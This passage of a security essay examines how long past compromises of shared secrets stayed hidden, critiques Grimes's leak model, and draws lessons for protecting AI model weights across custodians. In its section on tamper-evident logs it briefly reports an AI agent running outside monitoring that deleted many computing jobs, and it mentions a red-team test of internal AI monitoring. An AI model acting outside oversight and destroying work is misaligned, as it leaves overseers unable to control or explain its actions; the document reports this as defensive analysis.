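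A second bias works in the other direction. Long and damaging cases become famous, as Ames's and Hanssen's did, while short ones are soon forgotten, so the table probably includes too few of the short cases that were discovered. It necessarily includes no undiscovered cases. Nobody knows which bias is larger, because finding out would require counting compromises that are still secret.

Neither bias explains why eavesdropping went undiscovered for so much longer than theft. An exchange that has lost a billion dollars will usually notice the loss, whether or not anyone later writes about it.

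### Do secrets shared by many people leak?

One reason to doubt that many long-running compromises remain hidden is that somebody involved would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this argument into a formula. Each insider has the same small probability p of exposing the secret in any year, deliberately or by accident, and one leak is enough to end it. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate, which makes the chance of exposure within t years

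L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)).

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that had come out and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by then:

| Exposed secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
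| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Applying the formula to Crypto AG requires the number of people who knew, which nobody has published. Its payroll grew to more than 250 in the 1970s, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century — V*, but most of those employees did not know who owned the company. Suppose that 50 people knew, counting both insiders and their contacts in the agencies. With the highest leak rate, the chance of a leak in any year is 1 − (1 − 0.000245)^50, or about 1.2%. Over 50 years the exponent is −0.61, and the chance of exposure is 1 − e^(−0.61), or 46%. The other combinations are:

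| People who knew | Exposure within 50 years, lowest rate | Exposure within 50 years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 46% |
| 250 | 5% | 95% |

Half a century of secrecy is therefore unsurprising for a small group, even under a model designed to show that conspiracies fail. Grimes concludes that successful conspiracies probably stay secret more because they have few members than because those members are unusually discreet. He was arguing mainly against theories such as a faked Moon landing, for which he assumed 411,000 participants. His result is weak evidence that an operation needing only a few dozen people would be exposed.

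In the Crypto AG case, one leak was not enough to prove the compromise. In 1977, seven years after the purchase, Peter Frutiger correctly told the Swiss police who owned the company. He had lost his job as its head of development in March of that year, and he said in a 2020 interview that he had known about the operation and cooperated with it until his conscience made him stop. After Bühler's broadcast and the Baltimore Sun's article, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* quoted another account from inside the company in 1996, and *CovertAction Quarterly* published more in 1998. Crypto AG went on denying everything, and the proof came more than twenty years later.

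Under Grimes's method, the estimated leak rate depends heavily on which date counts as the disclosure. If 50 people kept the secret for 50 years, the rate is about 280 leaks per million people per year, close to his highest figure. Counting only up to the 1977 disclosure raises it to about 2,100, more than eight times his highest. People at Crypto AG evidently talked long before the public had proof, though one case cannot establish a general rate.

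Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, also distinguishes a leak from an accepted exposure. Police, journalists or officials have to believe the person who talks, and many confessions are false. Hagen adds that exposure may come too late to matter, because a conspiracy only needs to stay secret until it has achieved its purpose. By that standard, Crypto AG's owners had succeeded long before 2020.

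Hagen's main objection is that Grimes estimated the leak rate from three secrets that had all come out, so the sample leaves out every conspiracy that was still hidden. This is the truncation problem again, and it makes p too high. Grimes acknowledged this possibility but argued that his other estimates erred in the opposite direction. For PRISM, for example, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff as insiders. If only 3,000 of them knew, the same method gives a leak rate ten times as high. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

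Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the three secrets were not conspirators. Edward Snowden, for instance, was a contractor who discovered the surveillance and objected to it. Hagen replies on Grimes's behalf that all three worked inside the institutions concerned, but thinks the wider criticism still holds. The number of people who might discover a secret differs from the number keeping it, and neither has much to do with the size of the whole staff. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their work in medical journals.

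Other critics attacked the mathematics. A commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the values Grimes had used "completely unsupportable". Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equations for groups that shrink over time but did not change the version for a constant number of insiders, which was used for Crypto AG above.

Oddly, that version's result still depends on the unit of time. At the lowest leak rate, 411,000 Moon-landing conspirators reach a 95% chance of exposure after 3.7 years with yearly steps, but after about 1.8 years with weekly ones. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, switched to weeks and kept essentially the same lowest rate. The unit makes almost no difference for 50 people, so the main doubts about the Crypto AG figures concern the leak rate and the assumption that one leak is enough for exposure.

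### What went with early discovery

Except for the Athens wiretapping, the compromises that were discovered quickly had effects the adversary could not hide. A thief has to move money, and a forged certificate has to reach the browser it is meant to deceive. The Athens intruders just had to listen, and theirs was the only case of secret listening discovered within a year, because they made a mistake in their own software update.

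Discovery also required someone to be watching. Comodo's internal check was working when an intruder ordered certificates, but DigiNotar's was not working during its own intrusion. The Ronin theft was visible on a public ledger, and Fina's unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's address were in public logs, but neither record helped until someone looked at it.

The records were most useful when the adversary could not change them. The DigiNotar intruder could change the logs, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues did not treat a clean log as evidence that nothing had happened. Mandiant recommends sending logs to a central store immediately and raising an alarm if they stop arriving. In the WoSign case, Richard Wang could mislead Mozilla about the purchase but could not withdraw the filings from company registers.

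Well-founded suspicion was much less effective. Crypto AG's customers had complained about weak machines since the 1970s, and researchers had warned about Dual_EC since 2007, but neither led to prompt confirmation. Testing a product's output could not have exposed Juniper's altered constant, but it can reveal some faults. Checkoway and colleagues mention that researchers detected a flawed random number generator in Debian, a free operating system, this way.

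## What the record predicts for companies that hold shares of model weights

No leading AI developer has announced that it splits the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, among independent companies. Anthropic instead runs whole models at several companies. According to its February 2026 risk report, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, through Anthropic's own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

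A machine needs the weights to run a model, so each cloud presumably has a complete copy, at least while the model is running. As with certificate authorities, an adversary needs to compromise only one. If each of three clouds had a 5% chance of compromise, the chance of losing at least one copy would be about 14%.

### Who could steal the weights today

Anthropic aims to protect its strongest models against most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes from this goal state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. The insider exclusion would cover someone in the position of Aldrich Ames or Robert Hanssen. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company broadened that exclusion in May 2025; it had previously covered only highly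 sophisticated insiders working for a state.

The forum essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and argues that this includes any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The argument does not depend on any of these companies having tried to steal weights. It matters for custody because a company that hosts weights already controls the building and the machines.

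*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's next report, relays Anthropic's view that no frontier developer can yet stop the most capable states. The company expects the problem to get worse because it keeps adding computing power at providers whose security varies, and because stealing weights becomes more attractive as developers close off easier ways to copy a model's abilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, another blogger, thezvi, considers the exclusion of states unacceptable now that Anthropic has an unreleased model stronger than those it sells.

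No government is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Other recent incidents involved access to models or their outputs. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, a restricted model, for about two weeks, but they did not reach its weights. In September, American agencies accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

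The lack of a confirmed theft is only slightly reassuring. Copying leaves the original file unchanged. The known cases of secret listening and copying took a median of about six years to come to light, which is longer than any current frontier model has existed.

### One strong vault or several hosts

The main plans for stopping states from stealing model weights keep the weights in a few very secure places. RAND's 2024 study identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and then defined five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the study. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the highest level. They are designed for an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

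Their draft would keep weights in enclaves without outside network connections. Each enclave would be in a single facility, hardware would limit how fast data could leave, and two people would have to approve each critical operation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that run trained models under similar restrictions. RAND believes developers could build these sites today, but that their limited connectivity and fixed software would make them suitable mainly for national security and emergency work.

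Anthropic has moved partway toward isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built prototype environments, without matching physical security, to test how much isolation reduces productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon.

A developer can also try to prevent the host from reading the weights. Confidential computing uses hardware that decrypts data only inside a protected area that the host's administrators cannot inspect. Irregular notes that RAND strongly recommends it, where available, for models that need either of the top two security levels. The developer then has to trust the chip's designer instead of the host. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current commercial chips fall short of their requirements and that chip makers' threat models exclude physical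 attacks.

Dividing the weights would avoid this dependence on one chip, but it makes running the model very slow. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for computing on hidden inputs or weights. The largest conventional model that any of them had run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024, while the largest public models have passed a trillion. They projected the time each method would need for larger models:

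| Method | Time per token, 70 billion parameters | Time per token, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties and a trusted dealer | About 2 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| Three parties with secret shares | About 27 minutes | About 2.6 hours |
| Two parties without a helper | About 2.3 hours | About 13 hours |

An ordinary computer system takes tens of milliseconds per token for the smaller model. With three parties, a 500-token answer would take more than nine days. The trusted dealer saves time but adds a single point of failure, because a dealer who colluded with either party could break the secrecy. The dealer's preparatory keys for the smaller model would also take up about 1.4 terabytes, and the two-minute figure excludes the time needed to produce and deliver them.

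Most of the 62 systems assume that every party follows the protocol, though it may try to learn from what it sees. A custodian under an intelligence service's control might deviate from the protocol, and protecting against that takes more computation and communication.

Cheaper designs make stronger assumptions. *SLIP* (2024) splits a model between an expensive secure machine, which keeps the most sensitive part, and a cheap vulnerable one. It assumes attackers will reach the vulnerable machine, so the protection depends on one party, the one running the secure machine. In the layer-by-layer design by Long and colleagues, participants can run several machines and hide their identities. A stricter version would limit each participant to one part of the model, but enforcing that limit would require knowing who the participants really are, which Multichain's users did not know.

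For now, the practical choice is still to encrypt the stored weights and split the key, but this leaves the weights exposed on the machine that runs the model.

### How few of the cases test a threshold

Sorting the historical cases by kind of failure shows how few of them involved a threshold:

| Kind of failure | Cases | Cases with an advertised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Single-party compromise | Crypto AG, Juniper, Athens, Anom, Binance, TrustCor (suspected) | None |
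| Joint compromise | Cipher-machine makers, Comodo and DigiNotar, Salt Typhoon, Cold War espionage, Chainflip | Chainflip |
| Nominal separation | WoSign and StartCom, Bitfinex, Ronin, Multichain, Bybit | Bitfinex, Ronin, Multichain, Bybit |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Comodo intruder never had full control of both companies, and Bybit's signers had separate keys but relied on one supplier's page to see what they were signing.

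Only five of the sixteen cases involved a threshold. In four of those, the adversary apparently succeeded by compromising a single device, company, cloud account or supplier. These four cases are good evidence that thresholds can be much lower in practice than advertised, but they do not show that an adversary can defeat several custodians with different owners, staff and systems.

Chainflip comes closest to showing that, but nobody has published how many organisations the thief had to defeat, so at most one case truly tests a k-of-n arrangement.

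The espionage cases, such as East Germany's sources in all three West German intelligence services, show that one government can infiltrate several institutions at once. But nobody had divided a secret among those institutions, so the cases do not show whether a government could compromise enough holders to reconstruct one.

### How a rare common cause changes the odds

Suppose an adversary needs all of k custodians and each has a probability p of compromise during some period. A share b of those compromises comes from a cause that affects every custodian at once, such as a flaw in common software. The rest happen independently. The chance of losing all k custodians is then approximately

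P(all k) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)^k.

The first term is the chance of a common failure, and the second is the chance that every custodian fails separately. Engineers use a similar model, the beta-factor model, to estimate how often backup equipment fails together with the equipment it is meant to replace.

With p = 0.05, k = 3 and b = 0.1, the first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.045^3, or about 0.00009. The total is about 0.0051, or 1 in 196. Under complete independence it would be 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. If one compromise in ten has a common cause, losing all three custodians is therefore about 41 times as likely.

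| Share of compromises with a common cause (b) | 2 custodians | 3 custodians | 5 custodians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.0125% | 0.00003% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% | 2.50% |

Dividing the secret lowers the risk in every row, since a single custodian would have a 5% chance of losing it. But if b is 10%, going from three custodians to five hardly changes the risk, while reducing b to 1% cuts it by a factor of eight. *SharedRequest* (2026), a paper on hiding users' questions from an AI service, recommends increasing the number of parties that would have to collude. This helps against parties that betray the secret separately, but not against a single cause that compromises them all.

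For a 2-of-3 scheme, which gives the adversary a choice of pairs, the risk with b at 10% is about 1.1%.

The cases show that b is above zero, but not how large it is. With three custodians, common causes would account for about 80% of the occasions when all three failed if b were 1%, 98% if b were 10%, and over 99.9% if b were 50%. A collection of failed threshold schemes would therefore consist mostly of common-cause failures at any of these values, so the five cases cannot distinguish between them. Measuring b would require a count of all compromised custodians, including those in the many unremarkable incidents where the other custodians were not compromised.

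There is also no single value of b to measure, because it depends on the custodians and the adversary. At Multichain, anyone who took over the cloud account could reach every node, so b was close to 100% for that kind of attack. Custodians with different clouds, software and governments would have a lower b. A thief who finds one careless company may have no way into the next, but a state that wants a particular model can deliberately attack all its custodians.

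### What carries over to model weights

Three conditions from the historical cases also apply to model weights: the weights are valuable, governments want them, and few companies can host them. The third is the most worrying because it makes shared points of compromise hard to avoid. Custodians that compete for customers might still use the same chips, and the three large clouds that serve Claude all belong to American companies. The cipher-machine market shows what a government can do when it has power over most of the suppliers.

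Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce this risk by encrypting traffic between sites twice, with devices from different suppliers. Two customers who used Juniper's VPNs would not have had that protection. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryptors in a row can protect a long-distance link from a state attacker.

Model weights can be slow to steal because they are so large, an advantage that owners of ciphers and digital assets did not have. A signing key fits in a short message, but a model can fill several terabytes. If hardware limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, copying a two-terabyte model takes about 185 days. Mandiant's median time to detect an espionage intrusion was 122 days, by which time the thief would have about two thirds of the file. At ten megabits per second, the thief could copy the whole model in less than three weeks.

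This protection depends on what the developer splits into shares. If custodians hold shares of the weights themselves, each share is as large as the model, so a thief has to get several terabytes out of every site. If they hold shares of a short key, a limit on outgoing data will not stop a thief from taking the shares, and the developer also has to guard the encrypted weights.

However, nobody can freeze or block stolen weights the way platforms froze some of Binance's stolen assets and browser makers blocked DigiNotar's certificates. The certificate cases therefore understate the harm from a theft of weights.

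A stolen model loses some value quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best model in February 2026, and by August the company had several stronger ones. But an old model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears. An intruder who keeps access can also copy later models. If a company produces a new model every six months, an intruder who goes undetected for the six-year median could copy twelve models.

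Long delays in discovery make prevention more important for weights than it was in most of the historical cases. If Crypto AG's customers had learned of the compromise after ten years, they could still have protected their future messages. A developer that discovers a theft after six years can protect its next model, but most of the damage from the stolen one will already have happened.

### The systems that have not failed

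All sixteen cases are on record because something went wrong or looked suspicious. Custodians who kept their shares safe are not the subject of exposés. If thousands of divided systems work well for every one that fails, we can learn little from the failures about the next system. This selection bias is the strongest objection to drawing lessons from the cases, and it rules out using them to estimate how often custodians fail.

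The internet's root signing key is a good counterexample. DNSSEC, an extension of DNS, lets programs check signatures on the answers that direct them to websites, and the chain of signatures starts with this key. Since 2010, ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, has used the key at ceremonies that anyone can watch on video. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site must attend, because they have the physical keys to boxes containing the smartcards that unlock the signing device. No one is known to have stolen or misused the key.

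Sixteen years without a known breach is encouraging but weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. A system with a 17% chance of being breached each year would still have a 5% chance of lasting sixteen years without a breach. If a breach could stay hidden for six years, only the first ten years count, and the same calculation allows a yearly risk of up to 26%. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 0.51%, the figure for three custodians with b at 10%, would take nearly 600 years without a breach, added up across many similar systems. Showing that it is below 0.0125%, the figure for completely independent custodians, would take about 24,000 years.

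The ceremonies also do not test the separation of companies, because one organisation runs both sites and looks after the signing devices, even though the volunteers are independent. The ceremonies do support the idea that unconnected people and a public record make abuse by a few insiders harder.

Private measurement services are closer to split custody because they divide data between two organisations. In 2024 Mozilla tested a way of measuring advertisements in Firefox that split each report between a Mozilla server and one run by the Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit. Each server saw only random-looking numbers, and combining their results gave totals for many users. The two organisations are not known to have colluded, but if they had, they could have combined their shares privately without any user noticing. The reports were also worth much less to a foreign government than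 a frontier model would be.

An adversary who misuses the root key has to send somebody a false answer, which the victim could keep as evidence. The lack of reported compromises is therefore more informative for the root key than for the measurement service. Weight theft is more like a compromise of the measurement service, since a thief can use stolen weights without sending the victim anything. If a developer's custodians reported no theft for several years, the developer would have some evidence that careless criminals had not stolen the weights, but very little that a patient intelligence service had not.

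The objection is weaker against conclusions about how systems fail. Multichain's single cloud account would have been dangerous no matter how many other bridges worked. A developer can check whether its own custodians share such an account without knowing how common shared accounts are.

### Checks that the cases support

Five checks follow from the cases, and each would have missed something:

| Check | Would probably have caught | Would have missed |
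|---|---|---|
| Who owns each custodian | WoSign and StartCom | Crypto AG |
| Who can administer its machines | Multichain and Ronin | Chainflip |
| Where each key or share is, and who can use it | Bitfinex | Bybit |
| Logs that the custodian cannot change | DigiNotar | Eavesdropping through Juniper's altered constant |
| Outside review of the running software | Athens | Ames and Hanssen |

**Ownership.** A developer should compare what each custodian says about its ownership with company filings in every country involved, and repeat the check regularly because ownership can change. StartCom's owners sold it long after browsers had begun to trust it. Crypto AG's owners stayed hidden even from a police inquiry, so a check that finds no problem should count for less than one that does.

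The developer needs a list of everyone who can log in to a custodian's machines, reset its passwords or act on its behalf. The list should include the cloud account that the machines run under, which would have revealed the weakness at Multichain, and old permissions like the one that gave Ronin's intruders their fifth signature. Two custodians that rent servers from the same cloud provider are not fully independent, even if they have different owners.

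Someone should check where each share is stored and what a person must do to use it. A smartcard in a vault protected one of DigiNotar's certificate authorities, while Bitfinex reportedly had two of three keys on one device. Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve access to weights. This is a useful safeguard if that employee can independently see what the request will do, which Bybit's signers could not do for the transaction they approved.

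**Tamper-evident logs.** Custodians should send records of every access to a separate organisation as they occur, so that an intruder cannot rewrite them later. Anthropic plans to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and two incidents show why it needs them soon. In one, described in its August report, an AI agent running outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic could not confirm why because it had no record to examine. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the other, in which some of the company's safety filters did not run for eleven months because of a setting that also disabled the log of what they would have flagged.

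Even complete logs may show only that an authorised person opened a file. Anthropic's 2024 security plans included decoys such as fake model weights, which no employee has a reason to open. A decoy at each custodian could expose an intruder looking for something to copy.

**Outside review.** Reviewers should compare the software running on each custodian's machines with a trusted copy, using a computer the custodian does not control. Nobody did this regularly in Athens. Reviewers also need the time and freedom to look beyond a checklist, since the laboratory that certified Juniper's software failed to notice that one safeguard never ran. In early 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

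The same reviewers should compile a list of the chips, software and suppliers that the custodians have in common, because no custodian can see the overlap from its own records. At Chainflip, such a list would have shown that 100 separate shares could depend on one piece of code, though it would not have revealed the flaw.
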